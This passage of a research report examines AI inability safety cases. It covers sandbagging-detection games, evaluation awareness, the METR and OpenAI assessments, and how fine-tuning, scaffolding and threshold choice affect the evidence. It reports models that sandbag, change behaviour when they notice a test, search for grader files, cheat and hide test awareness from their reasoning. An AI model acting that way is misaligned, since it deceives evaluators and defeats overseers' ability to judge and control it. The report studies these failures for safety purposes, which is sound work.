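In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single demonstration improved its performance so much that the team correctly accused it of underperforming. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it ran out of time before it could train any model on capture-the-flag exercises, and its confidence that Oak was underperforming fell from 93% to 49%. Its final score was two out of five.

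After the game, the researchers confirmed that training on one demonstration of the right kind of task would have exposed Oak as well. This kind of training had always removed the sandbagging. The blue team still lost, partly because it lacked time and partly because the training improved honest models too, which made them hard to tell from sandbaggers.

This second difficulty hardly matters for an inability argument, because a developer doesn't need to know why a score rose. It can train every model on demonstrations and compare the higher score with its threshold. If an honest model gains ten points, the developer has found ordinary under-elicitation, which it also needed to know about. Two out of five is therefore too pessimistic a summary of what the games mean for inability claims.

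But the kind of demonstration matters a lot. Training on other tasks helped against Cedar, which underperformed almost everywhere, but did not reliably help against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training a model to stop refusing requests exposed neither model. So a developer can't train a model on harmless chemistry problems and assume that a hidden ability with weapons will surface. The developer needs at least one correct demonstration of the dangerous kind of task, from someone willing and able to produce it.

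DeepMind could have used this method on its awareness tests, where writing a demonstration takes little more than editing the right file. Because nine of the eleven tests are so alike, a model that passed after such training might only have learned a trick that works on them. But continued failure would have been much better evidence of inability than the original scores.

### How far does the evidence from locked models reach?

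Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to expose than models that sandbag because of their own goals. A locked model was trained to underperform, and a little more training can overwrite that behavior. A model that reasons about its situation might adapt to attempts to expose it, but it might also be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The two games used only ten models in all, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same original model. The tasks also had clear right answers, while dangerous work is often more open-ended.

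More recent work also weakens the reply. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) presents new test models that resist elicitation better. The researchers argue that if a test model gives up its hidden knowledge very easily, extracting that knowledge shows only that the model's resistance was weak. They build their models in stages, one of which increases resistance to prompting and another resistance to further training. They also have to show that the hidden knowledge is still there, since a model that had lost it would resist elicitation perfectly.

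Another approach is to rely less on demonstrations for elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses password-locked models and a tougher kind whose training also changes their internal representations when the password is absent. The method compares a model's internal activity when it is sandbagging with its activity when it is more honest, to find the components responsible for the sandbagging.

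A real evaluator has no password to make the model perform honestly. The researchers therefore write the first words of the model's answer themselves, which partly restores the hidden ability without any training. If such methods prove reliable, they would be most useful for tasks that nobody can safely demonstrate.

If fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's score, that is good evidence against the simple kinds of hidden ability that researchers have built, but it doesn't rule out the more complex kinds they can now build. A developer that seriously tries fine-tuning still has a much better argument than one that reports only the original score.

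### Knowing about a test and failing it on purpose

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, it enables a model to sandbag, or to present itself as safer than it is. It is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave.

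The 96% is not a rate of sandbagging, because a model that knows it is being tested can try harder, as students usually do in exams. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that some models search during tests for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about what the grader will reward. These models are trying to raise their scores, which can ruin a test in other ways but doesn't make them look less able than they are.

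A model can also believe that its situation is simulated without hiding a dangerous ability. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and attacked.

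But a model's awareness of being tested can change what it does. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. That is a serious problem for tests of good conduct. An inability argument depends on tests of skill, and the equivalent experiment would be to suppress the awareness and see whether the model solves more tasks. If it solved clearly more, that would be strong evidence that it had been holding back.

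In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for leaving out this kind of measurement. Anthropic had examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behavior. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, readers can't tell from this figure which way the choices went or how much they mattered.

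The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and measure different things, so nobody can combine them into an estimate of sandbagging. They do show that a developer can no longer assume its model hasn't noticed the test. DeepMind's case depended heavily on something like that assumption, and a similar case for a model like Mythos 5.2 would need direct evidence that the model was trying.

### What METR asked OpenAI

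METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 addressed this doubt more directly than either of the two published inability arguments. METR assessed whether GPT-5, or other models in the near future, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Its reasoning depended partly on GPT-5's measured abilities being too low to pose that risk, so it also had to consider whether the measurements were misleading.

According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" as well, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the results.

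The published report omits some of the checklist's wording and details. METR's Lucas Sato told a reader that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. A later METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has a table listing METR's key assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's assertions. METR assumed, for example, that the model had not been trained in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. According to the table, OpenAI asserted that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning.

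METR also explicitly assumed that there was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag. The template includes a similar doubt about a sudden jump (D8.3), but METR's assumption is about a real model, and the company that trained the model responded to it.

A developer's assurance is weaker evidence than a test, because the developer has an interest in a favorable report and may be sincerely wrong about what its training taught the model. But OpenAI knows things about the training that no outsider can learn by running the model, and a later investigation could prove a specific written assertion false. A developer that only lists sandbagging under "limitations" has committed itself to much less.

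Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal underperformance. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Anthropic's Mythos behaving as though it knew about a test while its written reasoning contained no trace of this. If a model can notice a test without mentioning it, it might also underperform without mentioning it. METR itself expected its approach to need considerable work as models improved.

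The DeepMind reviewers regard a low score as a lower bound on ability, because the model may be able to do more. METR treats its scores as rough upper bounds, because it has found that agents rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. Both can be right, since a model may be able to score higher on the test than it did and still be less useful in real work than its score suggests. But METR's finding comes from models that were presumably trying, so it can't be relied on for a model that wasn't. METR therefore still needed the checklist and the review of the reasoning.

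The sandbagging doubt remains *conceded* in both the cyber template and DeepMind's case, and the circularity charge is *unaddressed*. METR *narrowed* the doubt for GPT-5. It concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming, provided that OpenAI's answers were accurate and the model's written reasoning was a fair guide to what it was doing. Neither METR's reviews nor the experiments with locked models *answered* the doubt for frontier models in general.

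## Does the result survive better scaffolding and further training?

Even if testers bring out everything a model can do on the day of the test, the developer still has to support the claim that the model will stay unable to cause the harm for the months or years it is in use. This claim is step 5 in the standard structure by Clymer and colleagues. A sound test can't establish it alone, because the system people use six months later may differ from the one tested.

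Four kinds of change can make the difference.

| Change | Example | Who can make it if the developer runs the model | Who can make it if anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | The model gets a web browser | The developer, customers and users | Anyone |
| New scaffolding | New software lets the model remember earlier sessions | The developer, customers and users | Anyone |
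| Fine-tuning | Somebody trains the model further on chosen data | The developer, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | Anyone with the skill and the computing power |
| A successor | A newer model replaces the tested one | The developer | The developer |

New tools and scaffolding do not change the model itself, so a developer that watches only for changes to the model will miss them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A developer that applies an old test result to a successor model is relying on the two models being similar.

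### An early estimate of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) described the problem early on in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or having it choose among many candidate answers. To compare these techniques, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times the computation but without the tool, the gain is five.

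Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain from fine-tuning Toolformer to use tools was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 20-fold.

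Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above five. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

Davidson and colleagues based these estimates on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often limited to particular tasks, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with laboratory work. Developers now train models to use tools before release, so a test of a current model already includes some of the gains that came from additions after training in 2023. The estimates are better evidence that gains after testing can be large and cheap than of how large they will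 be for a current model.

### What DeepMind tested and what its staff would use

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* finds that DeepMind's claim is unclear about which system it covers and for how long. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind also does not explain how many copies would run, or what would happen to the safety case after an update to the model or its scaffolding.

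The agent in most of DeepMind's awareness tests had some tools, but it lacked the accumulated memory, internal documents and permissions of a real deployment. From these it might learn, for example, which monitor covers which folder. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either test the whole agent as its staff would use it or limit the claim to what it tested. Limiting the claim requires no further tests, but a claim about a model in a test environment can't justify deploying a different system inside the company.

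DeepMind acknowledged that better scaffolding might make its results out of date, so that doubt is *conceded*. The gap between the tested model and the deployed system is *unaddressed*.

### Four months without a measurable limit

The reviewers call DeepMind's four-month limit for successors informal because the company did not tie it to anything measurable. If a successor did twice as well on the stealth tests in the second month, the case would still be valid under the stated limit. The reviewers ask developers to say which model versions, deployments and levels of ability a case covers.

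This matters more because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities it claimed the model lacked. Understanding what another person believes, for example, helps a model deceive people but also makes a chatbot more useful. The reviewers therefore want the case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

DeepMind's wider testing program partly addresses this doubt. It sets "alert thresholds", and if a model stays below one, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either. The design is sensible, but it works only if abilities don't rise sharply between tests.

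A developer can give up an inability claim within four months, as OpenAI did in the same year. It judged o3, released in April 2025, to be below its "High" level of ability in biology, but by July it was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Treating a system as High does not prove that it is, and this case concerns biology rather than scheming.

Smaller updates raise the same doubt. The reviewers note that results for one version are not guaranteed to hold for a slightly altered one, and cite CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers running an already validated product. They say the June 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports the alert-threshold result for an experimental version from March.

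### How much $36 of computing bought

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a very small budget. They started with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and an existing scaffold. The imagined attacker spent less than $36 on eight hours' use of a single high-end graphics processor and had no help from experts or stronger models.

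The researchers tested five kinds of improvement. Three happen during an attack: making more attempts, allowing more commands per attempt, and having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure. The other two happen beforehand and carry over to new targets: training the model on its own successful solutions, and having it redesign the scaffold's workflow by trying each new version on practice exercises.

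On 36 exercises from a hacking contest for high-school students, the original agent solved 58% in a single attempt. Rewriting the instructions after each failure was the best method within the budget, and it raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

Part of this gain comes from counting a success on any attempt, so that part is available only where failed attempts do no damage. An attacker with a single chance has to rely on improvements made in advance. These also worked but needed more compute. Training on just 33 successful solutions raised the model's score on exercises it had not seen, and the model found better workflows for itself without any change to its weights.

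Wei and colleagues conclude that assessors should measure how much an attacker could improve the agent's performance within a stated budget, rather than report a single score. At the least, assessors should keep raising the number of attempts and commands until the scores level off, and show that they have.

### Does scaffolding still add much to newer models?

More recent results differ widely. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, build a scaffold for itself, which raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 compared with no scaffold. Scaffolds built by stronger models produced the largest gains. Different scaffolds fixed partly different errors, so an attacker who could tell which answer was right would gain more from using several scaffolds than from any one.

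This study gives reason to worry about later models as well as scaffolding, because a stronger model released next year can write better scaffolding for the model a developer tested this year. The older model's abilities then depend partly on progress elsewhere, which its own developer may have no part in.

The gains look much smaller when the starting point is already a working agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites earlier work in which tools added 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory added 5.6, while changes to the written instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3. It also notes that an agent with a deliberately minimal scaffold reached about 74% on a well-known set of software problems. It suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that each addition to a scaffold brings less than the one before.

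If that is right, a developer that tests its model with a decent scaffold already sees most of the gain, and one that tests without a scaffold may greatly underestimate what the model can do. The figures come from ordinary software work, though, and an average gain of five points could include a few dangerous tasks that the model couldn't do before. The largest single gain came from long-term memory, which is also a problem for DeepMind's case because most of its awareness tests took place within one session.

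Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that companies' current safety frameworks test models with good scaffolding but time each new assessment by training events, so nobody examines the result if the scaffold is rewritten between assessments. In their example, a coding agent writes a script for isolating its tests and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it check changes it previously couldn't, although the model is the same.

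The three authors, who work at a company called OnCorps, have proposed the decisive experiment but have not run it. It would hold the model fixed, add scaffold features one at a time and count how many new tasks the agent could solve. In their existing data on 55 software problems, each extra round of revision brought less improvement than the last. They also assume that a fixed model has a performance ceiling, whatever scaffold it uses. That would help a developer making an inability argument only a little, because the developer needs to know how far the tested score is below the ceiling.

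### OpenAI trains its own model to be dangerous

The most thorough attempt to answer the doubt about further training came from OpenAI, before it released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues saw that refusal rates are little evidence of what an attacker could do after training the refusals away, so they trained the model towards the harm themselves and then tested it.

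Their imagined attacker is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model this good from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version, with a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another, with a computer terminal, to be as capable as possible at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below the High level in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to get it there.

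They compared the results with o3, OpenAI's closed model, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 helps show whether the trained model reached the High level, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below it. The comparison with the open-weight models helps show whether the release would give attackers anything they couldn't already download.

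| Biology test | Experts' score | Trained gpt-oss against the experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | Lower | Lower |

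The training made a large difference in biology. On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the trained version did better than the experts. But the trained version still scored below the experts on the two tests of finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. In separate tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

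In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. The paper reports some successes when the models received hints, while the model card reports none. Two other methods, training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points.

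OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's original training data by about half, and Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who restores the missing knowledge. They found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. This suggests that restoring the material would bring no quick gain, though they still list it as something that could help.

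### Why did so much training add so little in hacking?

Wei and colleagues at Princeton got a large improvement for $36, while OpenAI got almost none with a far larger budget. Their starting points explain much of the difference. The Princeton team compared repeated attempts with a single attempt by an older model on fairly easy exercises. OpenAI counted success in any of 12 attempts from the start, and its model had already been trained extensively as an agent. If a developer has done this work before the test, an attacker can gain less by doing more of it afterwards.

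But the reasons for gpt-oss's failures are less reassuring. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Hacking practice did little to fix these weaknesses, but better scaffolding might help. Wallace and colleagues list their use of basic scaffolds as a limitation, citing earlier work in which agents did better when the scaffold tracked progress and passed subtasks to other agents. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds because more scaffolding could "substantially increase observed performance".

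The study therefore *narrowed* the doubt about further training. It supports a claim about attackers who have roughly the stated budget and use methods as good as OpenAI's in 2025. The doubt about better scaffolding remains *conceded*.

### What METR asked for

METR reviewed the method before the release, but OpenAI would consider only recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a passage comparing the draft paper with the final one, but reports that its conclusions did not change.

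METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent, and two of those concerned ProtocolQA. Because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, a model's score on ProtocolQA could decide whether it counted as High. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated the scores, retested all the models and added suitable training data.

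OpenAI also followed METR's urgent advice to describe the attacker's resources, separate refusals from genuine failures, and show how scores changed with more computing during the test. It only partly met METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them, so readers can't check how close the trained model came to them.

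OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counts eight. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for additional tests. OpenAI had 14 days to do the work, so it is understandable that it improved existing tests more readily than it added new ones, but the evidence is narrower than METR wanted.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, who also included SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It turned down three that reviewers had called urgent, including one to run every test with scaffolding that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part and expected little from repeating every test this way. Its own results make that plausible for this technique, but are much weaker evidence about the more elaborate scaffolds it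 had not tried.

METR also notes that the study left out the possibility that a biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the improved model. An attacker could then start from that model without paying for the training. OpenAI assumed an attacker working alone from the original release, so a budget limit that is realistic for one attacker may be too low to cover everything people will do to a public model over several years.

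### Margins, triggers and expiry dates

Developers have four main ways to deal with change after a test.

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A safety margin | Improvements that the developer can't observe | Depends on a forecast |
| A trigger for retesting | Changes that the developer makes itself | Somebody has to notice the change |
| An expiry date | Slow change that nobody notices | A sudden change can come before the date |
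| Testing the deployed system | A deployment that the company controls | The deployment can change the next day |

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a margin called a "safety buffer", in which developers would add protective measures before a model reached the level they currently considered dangerous. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues suggest a margin that allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus additional training that uses over 10% of the original computing. Once those allowances run out, the developer has to write a new safety case. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would fit easily within the training allowance.

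A margin can also cover successor models. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to set an upper bound on the abilities that OpenAI's models might reach over the following six months, and asked whether those would be dangerous. This is a better basis for a claim about the near future than one model's score, if the forecast is sound.

Triggers tie retesting to events. The DeepMind reviewers suggest retesting after a model update, a jump in measured ability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. But a series of small changes can add up without setting off a trigger. Suppose the danger threshold is 50%, the model scores 30%, and the developer retests only when it expects a change to add more than ten points. Three changes that add seven points each would take the model to 51% without a retest. An expiry date limits this drift, so triggers and dates work better together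 than alone.

Testing the deployed system is the most direct way to close the gap in DeepMind's case. This is practical there because the company decides which tools and permissions its staff's agents get. It is much harder for a public product, where each customer may build a different system around the model.

### When nobody can take the model back

Retesting and expiry dates are useful only if the developer can act on a bad result. A developer can remove a tool, restrict access or shut the model down if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. If a retest a year later showed that new scaffolding had made gpt-oss dangerous, OpenAI could warn people and hold back its next release, but it could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

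The developer of an open-weight model must therefore rely almost entirely on the margin it set before release. That margin must cover every improvement in tools, scaffolding and training for as long as people keep copies. A one-year allowance like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would be too short, because the developer could not take back those copies even if the new safety case due at the end of the year failed.

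Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with other open-weight models for this reason. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so they concluded that the release added little risk. They had not given the other models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

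This argument differs from an inability argument because it would still work if all the models were dangerous. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. If five releases each score four points higher than the last, each one adds little to what attackers already have, but together they add 20 points.

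## On what grounds was the threshold set?

A test score can show inability only after somebody decides which scores count as failure. That decision depends on how much harm is unacceptable and on what a model would have to be able to do to cause that much. These are three separate thresholds, though people often call them all "the threshold". A developer who wants to show that its model could not help anyone attack a power company, for example, needs all three.

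| Threshold | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How much harm is unacceptable? | Losses of more than $1 billion |
| Ability | What would a model have to do to cause it? | Raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Score | Which test result marks that ability? | Solving 50% of a set of hacking exercises |

If the model scores 30% on a test run without errors, the score is accurate but may not show inability, because the threshold may be too high. If a loss of $10 million was already unacceptable, less skill might be enough to cause it, so the ability and score thresholds might both be too high. If $1 billion is the right figure but an attacker could do that much damage with less than an apprentice's skill, the score threshold is still too high. And if apprentices typically solve only 25% of these exercises, the model has already reached their level.

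The dangerous mistake is a threshold that is too high, because it lets an able model count as unable.

### How much harm is severe?

DeepMind's main claim is that the model could not cause "severe harm", a term its scheming paper does not define. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind described severe harms in a separate April 2025 paper as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". DeepMind excludes anything that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, and includes the permanent destruction of humanity. It leaves the cases in between for society to decide, because it does not think a company should.

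That is a reasonable view about who should decide how much risk people bear, but it doesn't justify leaving a safety case without a figure. A developer can state the scale of harm its argument covers without claiming that anything smaller is acceptable. The reviewers similarly reply that, although society has no agreed definition, DeepMind has to make clear which harms are in scope. They point out that medical safety cases specify outcomes for patients and automotive ones use scales of injury.

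The reviewers based their definition on New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, and on the risk scale of the UK's National Protective Security Authority. Other definitions differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures from OpenAI and xAI, and Barrett and colleagues chose their own figures for their imaginary robotics company.

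| Source of the definition | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or severely injured | Over $1 billion |
| UK security authority | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| DeepMind's reviewers | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Over $1 billion |
| xAI (weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism only) | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
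| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Imaginary robotics company | Any death, or more than one casualty | Over $10 million |

The choice of definition affects which evidence counts against an inability argument. The CrowdStrike outage was severe by the reviewers' definition, but its estimated $2 billion cost to the UK is about a hundredth of the smallest loss that OpenAI's wording suggests. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would meet only the robotics company's definition.

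The reviewers' definition, like the two they drew on, covers only single incidents. If a model helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Goemans and colleagues recognize a related problem in the cyber template. They say a full safety case would have to show that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

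### Is a number better than a word?

Goemans and colleagues set their limit on cyber risk with the word "unacceptable" instead of a number, because they thought a number would suggest more rigor than their method has. They admit that the word leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The robotics exercise shows that their worry was justified. Its top claim is that the coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team assigned half of that probability to harms involving human malice and split the rest equally between scheming and mistakes, leaving 1 in 40,000 for scheming. But Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any derivation for the original 1 in 10,000 as an open defeater, and they say that the claim of staying below 1 in 40,000 needs more justification.

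Even without a derivation, a number lets people work out what the threshold implies, which they can't do with the word "unacceptable" alone. A chance of 1 in 10,000 every three months is about 1 in 2,500 a year. If 1,000 companies each ran exactly that risk, we should expect one unacceptable incident about every two and a half years. Some people would accept that rate and others wouldn't.

The DeepMind reviewers ask developers for a target of this kind, such as a maximum probability of harm per deployment period. Goemans and colleagues are right that nobody can calculate a pass mark for hacking exercises from such a target. A developer could still state the target and admit that its tests can't show whether the model meets it. The doubt about the harm threshold is *conceded* in the template and *unaddressed* in DeepMind's scheming case.

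### Why the stealth of the most skilled humans?

DeepMind itself listed three reasons why a model might do harm with less stealth than the most skilled humans. The model might write code that the people checking it can't follow, act faster than they can respond, or have more opportunities than any employee. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either lower the threshold or make a stronger case for its oversight.

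More opportunities for sabotage don't necessarily mean more danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1% chance of escaping notice. A thousand attempts would produce about ten successes, but overseers would have a 99% chance of catching the first attempt and could then shut the model down. The extra opportunities matter most if overseers respond slowly or treat each failed attempt as an ordinary bug.

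Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A model may use strategies that no human would use, so a comparison with humans could understate the risk however skilled the humans are. They found no alternative threshold and rated the problem "structural" for the inability branch. They relied instead on other protections, including physical limits on what the robot can do. That may work for a robot, but it means abandoning the inability argument.

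The other half of DeepMind's argument relies on "basic" situational awareness, which DeepMind does not define precisely. Barrett and colleagues warn that people could therefore design or interpret the tests to reach the conclusion they want. This problem is easier to fix, because a clear definition written before testing would prevent much of it.

The template sets its ability threshold at the level of an apprentice, which is easier to defend because researchers can recruit and test real apprentices. But a threshold based on beginners is little help in judging the risk from experts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' frameworks generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

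### What the human baselines can settle

The reviewers quote admissions that DeepMind's thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary" and that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt". They also list as a defeater that the pass rate for situational awareness may be too low. If a model counts as unable when it scores below that rate, an arbitrary rate could be too low, which errs on the side of caution, or too high, which is dangerous because a capable model could count as unable.

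For stealth, DeepMind compares the model with a small number of people, and the result is reversed on two of the five tasks.

How much this matters depends on who the people were. If they were ordinary volunteers, a model that does worse than they do is probably also worse than the most skilled humans, which supports DeepMind's argument. Beating the volunteers on two tasks also doesn't show that the model has reached the top human level. But DeepMind would then have no measurement of top human performance, so nobody could say how far below it the model is.

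According to the reviewers, current models in DeepMind's decision sabotage test swayed people's choices between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. Without a justified threshold, a reader can't tell whether those figures are alarming or harmless.

These doubts about DeepMind's score thresholds are *conceded*. The template proposes setting the threshold by testing real non-experts and apprentices, but it contains no scores to criticize. Goemans and colleagues warn that a lack of reliable data from human experiments makes an inability case less credible.

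A small experiment would not be enough to set the threshold. Suppose ten apprentices attempt the exercises and solve 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points (a measure of how widely their scores vary). With so few people, the true average for apprentices could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%, so a threshold of 50% might be 11 points too high. Testing 40 apprentices would reduce that uncertainty to about five points either way.

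The developer also has to decide which apprentice to use as the standard. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 37% of apprentices score below 45%. A non-expert whom the model raises to 45% would outscore more than a third of apprentices but still be below the 50% threshold. If the developer instead used an apprentice whom 90% of the others outscore, the threshold would fall to about 31%.

Volunteers may also try less hard than criminals. Low effort from the apprentices lowers their scores and therefore the threshold, which errs on the side of caution. Low effort from the non-experts working with the model is dangerous, because the test then understates how much the model helps.

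### How cautious is a cautious threshold?

Goemans and colleagues answer the doubts about attackers' secret improvements and secret training data in the same way, by setting "sufficiently conservative" thresholds that leave room for a model to improve after the test.

This reply works only if the developer knows roughly how large the improvement could be. In the experiments covered earlier, some additions raised scores by a few points, while training on a single demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35. A 15-point margin would cover the small gains but not the large one. Secret data is even harder to allow for, because the developer can't measure what it would add. If secret scaffolding and secret data could each add ten points, the developer would need a 20-point margin to cover both.

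A margin of any practical size can fail if the model sandbags. The model could score near zero whatever its real ability, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% wouldn't catch it.

Even when the developer can estimate how much later tools, scaffolding and training will raise the model's score, allowing for those gains can use up a seemingly comfortable gap between the score and the threshold. Suppose the model solves 12 of 40 exercises (30%), the threshold is 50%, and the developer allows 15 points for later gains.

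It must also allow for luck, because another 40 exercises of the same kind might have given a different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of exercises. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, it gives about 14 points. The total is:

30% + 15 points + 14 points = 59%

This is above the threshold, so the developer has not shown inability. It hasn't shown that the model is able either, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

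The developer could make this calculation less pessimistic by using a one-sided margin of about 12 points, since it only needs to worry that the model is better than it looked. The total would still be 57%. The allowance for later gains makes more difference. Without it the total is 44%, and any allowance above about six points raises the total above 50%. The verdict therefore depends on the forecast of later gains as well as on the test result.

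With 40 exercises and a 15-point allowance, the model could solve at most eight and stay below the threshold. Running 400 exercises would reduce the margin for luck to about 4.5 points, so a score of 30% would give a total of 49.5%, just under the threshold.

But that treats the 50% threshold as exact. If it comes from the ten apprentices, it could be wrong by 11 points. The two errors are independent and unlikely to be at their worst together, so statisticians combine them by squaring each, adding the squares and taking the square root. For 400 exercises this gives about 12 points instead of 4.5, and the total rises to about 57%. Past some point, the developer learns more by testing more people than by giving the model more exercises.

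The formula also assumes that the exercises are a fair sample of the relevant skills. If the evaluators picked exercises that the model tends to fail, the margin for luck doesn't correct for that bias.

### The thresholds that developers publish

The Frontier Model Forum describes four kinds of threshold. One is based on training computation, which is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to risk. Another is based on risk itself, meaning the probability and severity of harm. People care about risk most directly, but it is hard to estimate. A third is based on how much the model contributes to a particular harmful outcome. The fourth, which most developers use for their cyber thresholds, is based on an ability. Abilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to it than computation.

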